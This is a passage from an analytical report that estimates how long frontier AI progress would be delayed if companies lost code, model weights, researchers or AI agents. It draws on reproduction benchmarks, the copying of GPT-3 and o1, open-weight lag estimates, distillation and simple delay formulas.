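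More surprisingly, these agents failed on most papers even when nothing was missing. On average, failed attempts used only 29 per cent of the computing time allowed. The agents' most common error was to write out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An experienced researcher would know to check, and would often know which number to check first.

The strongest models do much better when they have to replace only one part. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a test by researchers at Berkeley. They took the software from 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution and left everything it depended on. With five hours and no internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a replacement that beat the published version in 28 cases. For an organisation that has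 lost one important file and kept the rest, the delay might therefore be as short as an afternoon. But the agents had to beat the published code's performance, not recover its method, so the test is better evidence of how fast a lost capability can return than of how fast someone would have the same idea again.

Agents do less well outside computer science. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, tested ten configurations of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, where agents have to operate specialised simulation software. The best configuration fully reproduced 13 of the papers, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any of the ten. Average scores for partial progress ranged from 27.5 to 59.1 per cent.

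An agent can reproduce a paper in hours instead of weeks, but if it fails, a person may still have to spend those weeks, although a half-finished attempt can give them a start. An agent that reproduces 15 per cent of papers therefore does little to shorten the average delay. One that reproduces 58 per cent could halve it if the papers it fails on were no harder than the rest, but they probably are.

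All these tests also give the agent a target, either a published number or a working program to beat. If a team lost a result before publishing it, an agent trying to reproduce it would have no such target, and it would be much harder to tell when the work was finished.

### GPT-3 and its copies

To reproduce a large model, a team has to read the paper, write the code and then train the model, and the training alone can cost millions of dollars. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by Ben Cottier, follows what happened after OpenAI published its work on GPT-3 in May 2020. OpenAI let customers use this language model over the internet but did not release the weights. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI published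 its work. OPT-175B was also the first model as good as GPT-3 that other researchers could download.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project time | 92 days | 78 days |
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |

Most of these figures are estimates, and the $49 million could be anything from $15 million to $130 million. Even so, Meta clearly saved far more money and labour than time. If both core teams worked full-time throughout, OpenAI used 2,300 person-days and Meta 858, but Meta's project was only two weeks shorter. Some of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and from free software that companies had released in the meantime for training large models. Copying GPT-3 in the summer of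 2020 would have cost much more.

Meta's project took only about a ninth of the 23 months, and most of the rest presumably passed before it began. Organisations waited for different reasons. Universities and small groups lacked money. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that none of them had built a comparable model on their own within two years. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3, but the largest model it trained had 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

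DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers they needed. According to Rethink Priorities, they hadn't built such a model sooner because they didn't yet appreciate how useful it would be. DeepMind was already paying attention to large language models and needed seven months to produce a better one. Google was paying less attention and took about 18 months.

Meta could afford $6 million, so a lack of money does not explain its wait. It may have gained a little as computing became cheaper, but it probably didn't want a copy of GPT-3 any sooner. Few companies wanted an early copy, and the several that built models of similar size and purpose from May 2021 onwards were pursuing their own research rather than trying to match OpenAI's model exactly. The 23 months are therefore a poor guide to how long a determined company would need. A company with money, staff and a published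 paper to work from could apparently make a copy less than three months after deciding to.

Cottier also estimated how far money could replace experience. With about $2 million for computing, a group would have needed skills and equipment that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more mistakes and would have needed only about four people with a combined two years' experience training large language models. An AI company that lost its best engineers but kept its budget could therefore make up for some of the loss by paying for failed training runs.

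One of Cottier's estimates comes close to a world delay. He thought that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research behind it, someone else would have taken about six months to discover one or the other, with a range of 1 to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement rather than a measurement. If there was an even chance of discovery within six months, the rediscovery rate was about 75 per cent a year, compared with the 2 to 3 per cent that Clancy derived for ordinary scientific papers.

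### AlphaFold 2 and o1

Two later cases show how fast others can follow when they badly want the result. The first is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small team of academics built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The academics knew the general outline of DeepMind's design, but DeepMind did not publish the details until July 2021, on the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

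RoseTTAFold was slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 2. It scored about 80 per cent on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90, so RoseTTAFold was twice as far from a perfect score. RoseTTAFold's final training took four weeks, which left about six months for the design and everything else. Nobody knows how long the team would have needed to close the gap alone, because DeepMind's paper then explained how to do it.

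OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several companies released their own within months. DeepSeek's R1, one of these, may have needed only a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. The Epoch AI article mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed.

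Companies probably took less time to follow o1 than GPT-3 because they already had teams and chips ready and expected any large improvement in language models to be worth copying.

### How far behind the followers are now

Epoch AI regularly estimates how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies with much less computing power than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

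| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

To measure the general lag, Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. It then finds when closed models first reached the score of the best open one. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But each score has a margin of error of several points, and these two ranges overlap widely, so the lag measured for a single model could easily be wrong by months. The average lag of four months is more reliable, though the rise from three months to four is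 too small to show that the gap is growing.

The lag may be longer in cyber work because some abilities are harder for followers to copy, though the choice of tests may also explain it. Either way, a single figure for the lag hides differences between abilities, and the general figure would be the wrong one for a government worried about cyberattacks.

The length of a world delay usually depends on how far behind other closed companies are, and these companies are closer together. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 two weeks later, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in April. The differences are well within the margin of error. But the scores cover only released models, and a company may have a much stronger one in testing.

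### What a follower lag contains

Much of a four-month lag probably comes from a shortage of chips rather than missing knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI put together, according to Epoch AI. A company with so few chips trains smaller models and can run fewer experiments, so it would fall behind even if it knew everything its rivals knew. For the same reason, a leading company that lost its records but kept its data centres might recover faster than the lag suggests.

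If a training run takes three months, a follower that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release would still finish at least three months behind. With an average lag of four months, that would leave only one month to work out how the new model was made and prepare for training. So followers must usually have been working on similar ideas before the leader's model appeared.

The dates of release can hide part of the lag. If the leader holds a finished model back and the follower doesn't, the gap looks shorter than it is:

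true lag = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four months, according to Rethink Priorities. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after that paper appeared, so it was about eleven months behind. DeepMind then delayed its own paper by nine months, which made the gap between the publication dates much longer than the actual lag. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it.

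Followers catch up partly by hiring people who have already done the work. For instance, researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Researchers also talk to friends at other companies. But hiring doesn't clearly favour followers, because knowledge moves both ways and the richest companies can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

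Knowing that a result is possible also helps others reproduce it. In Cottier's study, publicity about what GPT-3 could do was the most important factor speeding up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software. As with the atomic bomb, people who had not been persuaded by arguments alone committed money once they saw a result.

### Learning from the leader's model

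Followers can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This can take relatively little data. DeepSeek passed much of R1's ability on to smaller models with 800,000 examples, or about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. If the accusation is right, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train those smaller models.

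Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. On a test of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, which could help explain why the lag is longer for some abilities. A company that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to let it learn by trial and error, which needs more chips and a lot of engineering.

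Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. It finds distillation the most convincing of the ways to catch up that it considers, because copying other companies' methods helps rich companies as well as poor ones.

### If the leader's work disappeared

All published lags in reproducing AI results are for followers who could learn from a leader. They could read its papers, query its models, hire its staff and see which approaches worked. If the leader lost its work and stopped, its nearest rival would lose this help.

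The earlier formula for losing both finished work and speed applies here, with the rival's lag in place of the lost work. If a rival is four months behind and keeps 80 per cent of its speed, it needs five months to reach the leader's present level, and it reaches a milestone that was a year away for the leader eight months late. If it keeps only half its speed, it needs eight months and reaches the milestone 20 months late. Nobody has measured this slowdown for a real company. It would be smaller for a rival that is nearly level with the leader than for one that depends on distillation.

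The delay would be even longer if the leader's papers and public models also disappeared. Salunkhe and colleagues' agents reproduced little more than a third as many papers without code as with everything. Without the papers either, the agents would have had no method to follow and no reported results to check theirs against. The academics who built RoseTTAFold needed seven months to get most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, even with an outline of its design. Without that outline, or the knowledge that such accuracy was possible, they might not have tried.

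But some of a company's public work would outlast the rest. Papers and open weights exist in far too many copies for anyone to erase. By late 2022, hundreds to thousands of researchers could download OPT-175B. Customers can use a closed model, by contrast, only through the company's own computers. If those computers stopped, people could distill the model only from answers they had already saved. Former employees would still remember how they had built it, and everyone would still know that it had worked.

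A leader's unreleased work is the hardest to replace. Rivals have no paper to read and no model outputs to train on, and they may not know that the model exists. The lag between released models therefore gives little idea of how long rivals would need to match an unreleased one.

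## What leading AI companies know that others do not

A rival trying to replace an AI company's unreleased work would have to find out how the company trains its models. Some of what the rival lacked would be algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that let a developer train better models or use less computing power. But a company's private knowledge also includes more ordinary things, and much of it is already in files:

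- Training methods. The code that starts a training run contains every setting, but often not the reason anyone chose it.
- Data. A company stores the text it trains on and the programs that filtered it. Even companies that publish their weights tend to keep the mixture of data secret.
- Code for very large runs. Training a frontier model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, and some of them fail along the way. The code deals with most failures, but engineers learn from experience which warning signs they can ignore.
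- Records of failed experiments. Software logs the numbers automatically. Often only the person who ran the experiment knows whether the idea was bad or the program had a bug.
- Judgement about what to try next, which is mostly in people's heads.

An AI company has written down more of its knowledge than the laser laboratories or the makers of Fogbank did, because a computer can run only what somebody has written out in full.

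Companies think this knowledge would help their rivals. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has a strong incentive to redact too much, so the redactions don't show how large the advantage is.

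### How much of a model's score comes from secrets

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what private methods are worth. They gathered data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each, they recorded the computing power used in training and the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering many subjects. They then fitted an equation of this form:

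score = a + b × log(computing power) + period + company + remainder.

The period term covers improvements that developers in general had made by that date. The company term is high if a developer's models consistently score higher than other models from the same period that used the same computing power. The remainder is the part of an individual model's score that the equation doesn't explain.

Mertens and colleagues also converted these terms into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a company's models score as well as other models that used three times the computing power, its methods provide a threefold gain.

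Across all 809 models, computing power explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores and company effects about 14 per cent. Nearly half of the variation was left unexplained. Computing power mattered far more at the frontier. The best model in the first year of the data was Meta's Llama 2, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much computing power. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to computing power, and put the general figure for frontier models at 80 to 90 per cent. Over the same period, developers' shared methods improved by a factor of only 7.5.

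Efficiency also varied widely within each company. Even after adjusting for release date, a company's model at the 90th percentile for efficiency used computing power 41 times as efficiently as its model at the 10th. Some of these models were probably built for purposes other than doing well on this test, but such a wide range suggests that companies do not apply one secret recipe to every model.

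The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so they provide little evidence about the methods that have mattered most since. The study relies on outside estimates of computing power for the large closed models, though leaving those models out did not change the main result. The company effects are also least certain for some of the companies whose secrets matter most. The study estimates that OpenAI's methods give it about a tenfold advantage over small developers, but the margin of error includes no advantage.

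A more basic problem with using the study to estimate a delay is that its equation attributes the whole improvement to computing power, although the improvement also depended on what engineers knew. A company can use 5,000 times as much computing power only if its engineers know how to keep a run of that size going. Without that knowledge, it would lose much more than the 14 per cent that company effects explain, even if it kept every chip.

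### What it costs to find out what works

AI companies use most of their research computing power for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the split for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using earlier estimates for OpenAI and stock-market filings for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI).

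| Company | Period | Research spending on computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If the figures are taken at face value, OpenAI spent about nine dollars working out how to train its models for every dollar it spent training them. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learned what works could copy the results for a fraction of the cost. Similarly, a company that lost its trained models but still knew which methods had succeeded could skip most of the experiments when rebuilding them. If it had also forgotten the methods, it might have to pay for many of those experiments again.

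Nine to one is an upper limit, however, because the other spending also paid for generating training data, basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and work on future models.

The two followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent more than three quarters of their research computing on something other than final runs, so public knowledge had not removed the need for experiments of their own. They may still need fewer experiments than the leaders, since they can see what the leaders have done, but a comparison of only three companies with wide margins of error can't settle this. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its Hailuo models.

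Repeating old experiments gets faster as a company's computing power grows. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If research gets the same share as before and prices haven't changed, OpenAI could in principle repeat all of its 2025 experiments in four months. It would probably need longer, because many experiments depend on earlier results. New research would have to wait in the meantime, but OpenAI could skip every experiment that somebody remembered as a failure.

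### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some methods are hard to rediscover because they look unimpressive in small-scale tests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main improvements on small models and added published estimates for the rest, they could account for a factor of less than 100.

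They think most of the gap comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their smaller comparison, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach the same result, and 29 times as much at a more demanding level of performance. They calculate that at 2023 budgets even an early transformer would have had an advantage of about 350 times. The second change was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022. The gain from this rule at 2023 budgets was about 3.7 times.

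Together the two changes account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The numbers are uncertain because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and they had to extrapolate to models thousands of times larger.

If a company lost its records of a method like this, its staff could try the right idea in a small experiment, see a modest gain and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. Finding such a method again would take expensive tests and someone with a reason to pay for them, such as remembering that the method had worked before.

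But the same study gives a reason to expect shorter delays. Both of the big changes are in the public literature, so no company will have to rediscover them. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, and most gave less than twofold. Losing many improvements at once may also set a company back less than one would expect from testing them separately. The separate gains, including the change to the transformer, multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements in combination gave a gain of only 7.9.

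These figures leave out most of what engineers know about keeping a large training run stable. Some of the changes that hardly affected efficiency made training much less likely to go wrong. The figures also leave out most of the gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress in AI software. A company can back up its data, as it can its code. If it lost both the data and the programs that filtered it, the staff would have to work out again which text to keep.

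### Two and a half months of foresight

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris guesses that the private information he would get inside a frontier AI company would be about as useful to him as knowing today everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. The median answer from company staff he asked was similar.

The estimate is about making AI go well, so it includes how companies train their models to behave safely and how managers react to bad news. Knowing these things would not help a rival much to build a stronger model. Shlegeris considers new training methods the least important of the things insiders know. He also knows more than most outsiders, because he regularly talks to researchers at the companies and hears rumours. Someone without those contacts would gain more from a job at one of them.

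The figure also doesn't measure how long anyone would need to rebuild a model. Someone can learn in a minute that a method works, but still needs engineers, chips and a training run to use it. An employee's inside knowledge is also incomplete, because companies restrict who may know what. Shlegeris thinks that learning what a technical employee knows would close more than half of the gap between his own knowledge and the chief executive's, which still leaves a good deal out.

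His examples show that some secrets were much better protected against loss than others. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. If DeepMind had lost its results before publishing, outsiders would have learned of them later, but at least two other leading companies would have kept using them. OpenAI had the method behind o1 by November 2023, about ten months before it released the model, but Shlegeris has heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors had the method too. If OpenAI had lost the work in those months, the world might have waited considerably longer for reasoning models, and OpenAI's staff might have underestimated the damage.

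Shlegeris expects outsiders to know less in future if one company pulls ahead by using AI in its own research. A company confident of its lead would have less reason to release its best models. Faster research would also mean more progress in 2.5 months.

### When staff change companies

Staff moves give some idea of what experienced people can do without their old employer's files. In 2021 former OpenAI employees, including several who had built GPT-3, founded Anthropic. They had to write new code, collect new data and find their own computers. By that December they had published research on a language model with 52 billion parameters, a bit under a third of GPT-3's size. They released the first Claude model in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4.

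So a group with experience and money needed about a year to train a large model, and about two to offer a competitive product. The British scientists who came home from Los Alamos without their papers were in a similar position, but the AI researchers were faster. They could buy chips, whereas Britain had to make plutonium, and the paper describing GPT-3 was public. The two years also included hiring staff for a whole company, and some months when Anthropic had a version of Claude but had not released one.

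OpenAI had lost some of its most experienced people but kept its code, its records and most of its staff. According to Shlegeris, it finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before the release, or roughly a year and a half after those people left. GPT-4 might have come sooner if nobody had left, but any delay was too short for OpenAI to lose its lead.

Meta tried to gain experience quickly by hiring. In the summer of 2025 it recruited researchers from several rivals, some with extremely large pay packages. It already had plenty of chips and had been training language models for years. Yet in April 2026, about nine months later, Epoch AI still considered it an open question whether the hiring had worked, and Meta's next generation of models was yet to come. So hiring people with experience from elsewhere does not produce a new frontier model within a few months, even for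 one of the richest companies in the world.

Anthropic's founders had already worked together, while Meta's recruits came from different companies and joined an organisation that was being rearranged around them. This fits research finding that inventors did better after a bankruptcy when they moved with former collaborators. But two cases can't show that this was the reason, especially as the frontier was far more expensive to reach in 2025 than in 2021.

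### Agents that write everything down

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading companies, and they are getting good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this second skill separately from programming. One model, the Researcher, described each experiment in words. Another, the Coder, wrote and ran the program, logged the measurements and sent back a report, and the Researcher then chose the next experiment. The eight tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. For comparison, 24 human experts acted as the Researcher with the same Coder, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

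The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The plausible range was 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert.

Working this way leaves a description, a log and a report for every experiment, including failures that a busy researcher might never write up. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model spend longer reasoning between experiments, it often also recorded a predicted result and the conditions for stopping early. Human researchers usually keep such expectations in their heads, so some of the judgement that used to be tacit is now being written down.

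One comparison suggests that these reports contain most of what a researcher needs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 times the human standard when it read only the Coder's reports, and 0.80 when it wrote and ran all the code itself. The margins of error are wide, and the Researcher could ask about the Coder's progress. Still, the result is very different from Stepnogorsk, where the staff could not make a weapon from extensive written instructions.

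Models can also partly fill gaps in a record. Jaffe and Sherburn showed models the earlier experiments from an attempt and asked them to predict the score of the next one. The best models were about halfway in accuracy between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible. A company that lost some of its logs could use such predictions to decide which experiments to repeat, if enough of the other logs survived.

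TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on, and people still seem better than models at proposing research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. A proposal that nobody published may still have been good, since experienced researchers often disagree. Anthropic built a test from 92 choices between two safety research proposals, and estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77 per cent of the time.

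The models in TasteVal also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a good result was luck, whereas the strongest human experts did. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. They classified 540 of the models' entries and found no component that was new to the literature, but they found none in the human experts' entries either. For now, then, losing senior researchers would probably hurt a company most in deciding what to work on and in judging which results to believe.

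### What a company loses when its agents stop

A company that relies on AI agents can slow down if it loses them, even if it keeps all its documents and employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If both figures are right, Anthropic without its agents would work at 1.2 times its old speed, or 60 per cent of its present speed. If the agents never came back, a milestone that is now a year away would arrive eight months late.

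This figure is rough because METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. The true delay could also be longer, because the calculation assumes that the staff could go back to working as they did before. Some would be out of practice at writing code, and newer employees might never have done the work without an agent. The weapons designers who stopped testing for three years came to trust their calculations too much, and an AI researcher who mostly reads agents' reports could lose judgement in a similar way. There is little evidence yet on how quickly that happens.

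Agents also remember less than people do when the records disappear. A researcher whose notebook burns can still recall the main results and the worst mistakes. An agent starts each new task with what its model learned in training and whatever files it can read. Unless the company has trained a model on its experiments, deleting the logs removes nearly everything the agents learned from them. Their human colleagues would remember the successes, but probably few of the thousands of failures.

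A company can copy an AI agent perfectly, which it can't do with an employee. If the weights and logs survive in a second location, and the company has chips to run the model, the restored agent is exactly as capable as the old one and needs no training period. Losing an agent might therefore delay work by a few days or many months, depending almost entirely on the backups.

The staff would have the hardest time if they kept the code but lost the agents that wrote it. They would have millions of lines that none of them had written and perhaps none had read closely. A different model could explain much of the code, and companies can rent one from a competitor if their own is unavailable. Without any capable model, the staff would be in much the same position as Raff was when authors never answered his emails.

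## Estimating the delay from a loss of knowledge in frontier AI

No leading AI company is known to have lost its code, its model weights or most of its researchers all at once, so any estimate of the delay has to rely on assumptions. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are illustrative rather than measured.

### Turning lost efficiency into months

A company that loses some of its training methods can usually still train models, but it gets less out of each chip. Suppose the lost methods had tripled its efficiency, and that its effective compute grows tenfold a year. Its next model will then be only as good as one it could otherwise have trained some months earlier. The number of months is the time effective compute takes to triple. In general, the delay in years is

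ln(x) / ln(g),

where x is the factor lost and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. With x = 3 and g = 10, this gives 0.48 years, or about 5.7 months. The table shows the delay in months for other illustrative values.

| Factor lost | Growth of 5 a year | Growth of 10 a year | Growth of 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 12.0 | 6.0 |

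A tenfold loss delays progress only about twice as long as a threefold loss. If OpenAI lost the roughly tenfold advantage that Mertens and colleagues attributed to its methods, it would fall back by a year at tenfold annual growth. However, their estimate is uncertain enough that the true loss could be close to zero.

The formula assumes that the company never recovers the old methods and continues from a lower level at its old pace. If the staff can work the methods out again in two months, the delay will presumably be closer to two months than six. The formula therefore gives a rough upper limit on the delay, provided research doesn't also slow down.

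Adding up the delays for methods measured one at a time would overestimate the total. For the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the sum would be 16 months at tenfold growth, but the gain from all of them together corresponds to less than 11 months.

The formula also doesn't cover knowledge that a training run needs to finish at all, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together. A company without this knowledge can't train a large model until somebody works it out.

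### Ten results to find again

Suppose a company has lost ten results, and its staff would need three months on average to rediscover each one. A single team rediscovering them one after another would need 30 months. Ten teams working at the same time would need much less time, but still more than three months, because some results take longer than average and the company has to wait for the slowest.

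If the waiting times are exponential, which is what a constant rediscovery rate implies, the average wait for all ten is

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) = 8.8 months.

With ten teams searching, the first success comes after 3/10 of a month on average. The next takes another 3/9 of a month, because nine teams are still searching. Once only one team is left, it needs another three months on average, however long it has already spent. Together, the last two results take an average of 4.5 of the 8.8 months.

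The number of lost results therefore matters less than how hard the hardest one is. A hundred such results would take a hundred teams 15.6 months, less than twice the 8.8 months that ten results would take ten teams. But if one of those ten took a year on average while the other nine still took three months each, the wait for all ten would rise to 14.7 months. Halving the time needed for the hard result would then save about four and a half months, while halving it for all nine others would save less than two.

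A company can work on everything at once only if it has enough people and chips for ten teams and none of the results depends on another. A company that can pursue only a few results at a time will need between nine and 30 months.

The next model may not have to wait for all ten results, however. Suppose the results contributed equally to the factor of three in the earlier example. The teams would have eight of them after 4.3 months on average. Training the next model without the other two would set progress back by a little over a month, while waiting for them would take another four and a half months. The slowest result determines the delay only if nothing works without it, as with a missing component in an engineering project.

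### When the leader closes

If the company with the best models closes, its nearest rival then has the most advanced models, so the frontier falls back by about the length of the closed company's lead. Progress may also be slower afterward because fewer people are doing research.

Progress need not slow in proportion to the loss, since researchers at different companies often try the same ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard equation from economics in which the speed of progress in methods depends on research effort raised to some power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a power of one half, so quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed.

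If the closure removes a quarter of the world's research effort, and the speed of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power of one half, progress continues at √0.75, or 87 per cent, of its old speed. A milestone that was 36 months away then takes 41.6 months. If the company also had a two-month lead, its rivals have to make up those two months at the slower speed, so the milestone takes 43.9 months and the world reaches it almost eight months later than it otherwise would have.

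The right power is uncertain, and the delay also depends on whether the world loses only the researchers or their chips as well. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. In that model, losing a quarter of the researchers stretches the 36 months to 42.2. Losing a quarter of the chips as well stretches them to 48, because the two powers add up to one. After an ordinary commercial failure, though, creditors would sell the chips and the researchers would find other jobs, so most of the lost effort would return within months.

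All of these figures assume that research effort would otherwise have stayed level, but AI companies keep adding chips and staff. If effort doubles every year, both before and after the closure, the surviving companies take five months to replace the missing quarter, and the milestone arrives after 39.3 months rather than 41.6. From then on, the world reaches each level of effort five months later than it would have without the closure. The delay from the slowdown therefore levels off at no more than five months, however distant the milestone.

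### What rivals were learning from the leader

Rivals may also slow down because they can no longer learn from the leader. Gan proposes an equation for this, in a paper about whether two countries could agree to pause frontier AI. The follower's speed is

own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level).

The second part is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely more on its own research.

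A follower can therefore take longer than its lag to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, and u is the ratio of its progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months. Suppose the follower had been keeping pace six months behind. If it had learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in six months. If half of its speed had come from diffusion, it would need 8.3 months, and if four fifths had, about 12.

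Gan's main example uses a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Together they imply that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, but this share is an estimate that depends on the assumed lag. In the simpler constant-speed version, with the catch-up time still at 12 months, the share is 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month lag.

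In this example, the leader has paused but still has its knowledge, and some of it keeps reaching the follower. If the leader's work vanished, this diffusion would stop at once. A follower left with a fifth of its former speed would need 30 months to cover a six-month gap. In Gan's full model, the follower also gains chips and uses better models in its own research over time. With diffusion removed from that model, the follower would need about 20 months, using Gan's numbers.

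Twenty months is probably a large overestimate of the delay if one AI company shut down. Gan's follower is a country whose own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace under the same conditions. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, Gan finds that it catches up in 4.4 months. When both sides pause for a year but keep adding chips, the weaker follower's catch-up time also falls, from 12 months to 8.6, although the gap has not changed. The leading closed companies are much more like the well-equipped follower, and they would still have every published paper.

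### Five losses compared

The ranges below are judgements based on this arithmetic and on cases where companies have copied, rebuilt or left behind earlier work. In the first three rows, the company leads its nearest rival by at most three months.

| What disappears | Delay to the company | Delay to the world | What the range mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code archive, while the staff remain | 1 to 6 months | 0 to 3 months | Stray copies, and whether experiment records went too |
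| Half the researchers, while the records remain | 2 to 12 months | 0 to 3 months | How fast replacements learn, and where the others go |
| The weights, while the method remains | Days to 5 months | 0 to 3 months | Backups, and the length of a training run |
| The leading company | It does not recover | 1 to 8 months | Its lead, and who takes on its staff and chips |
| All private knowledge everywhere | 6 months to 2 years | The same | How much large training runs depend on unpublished experience |

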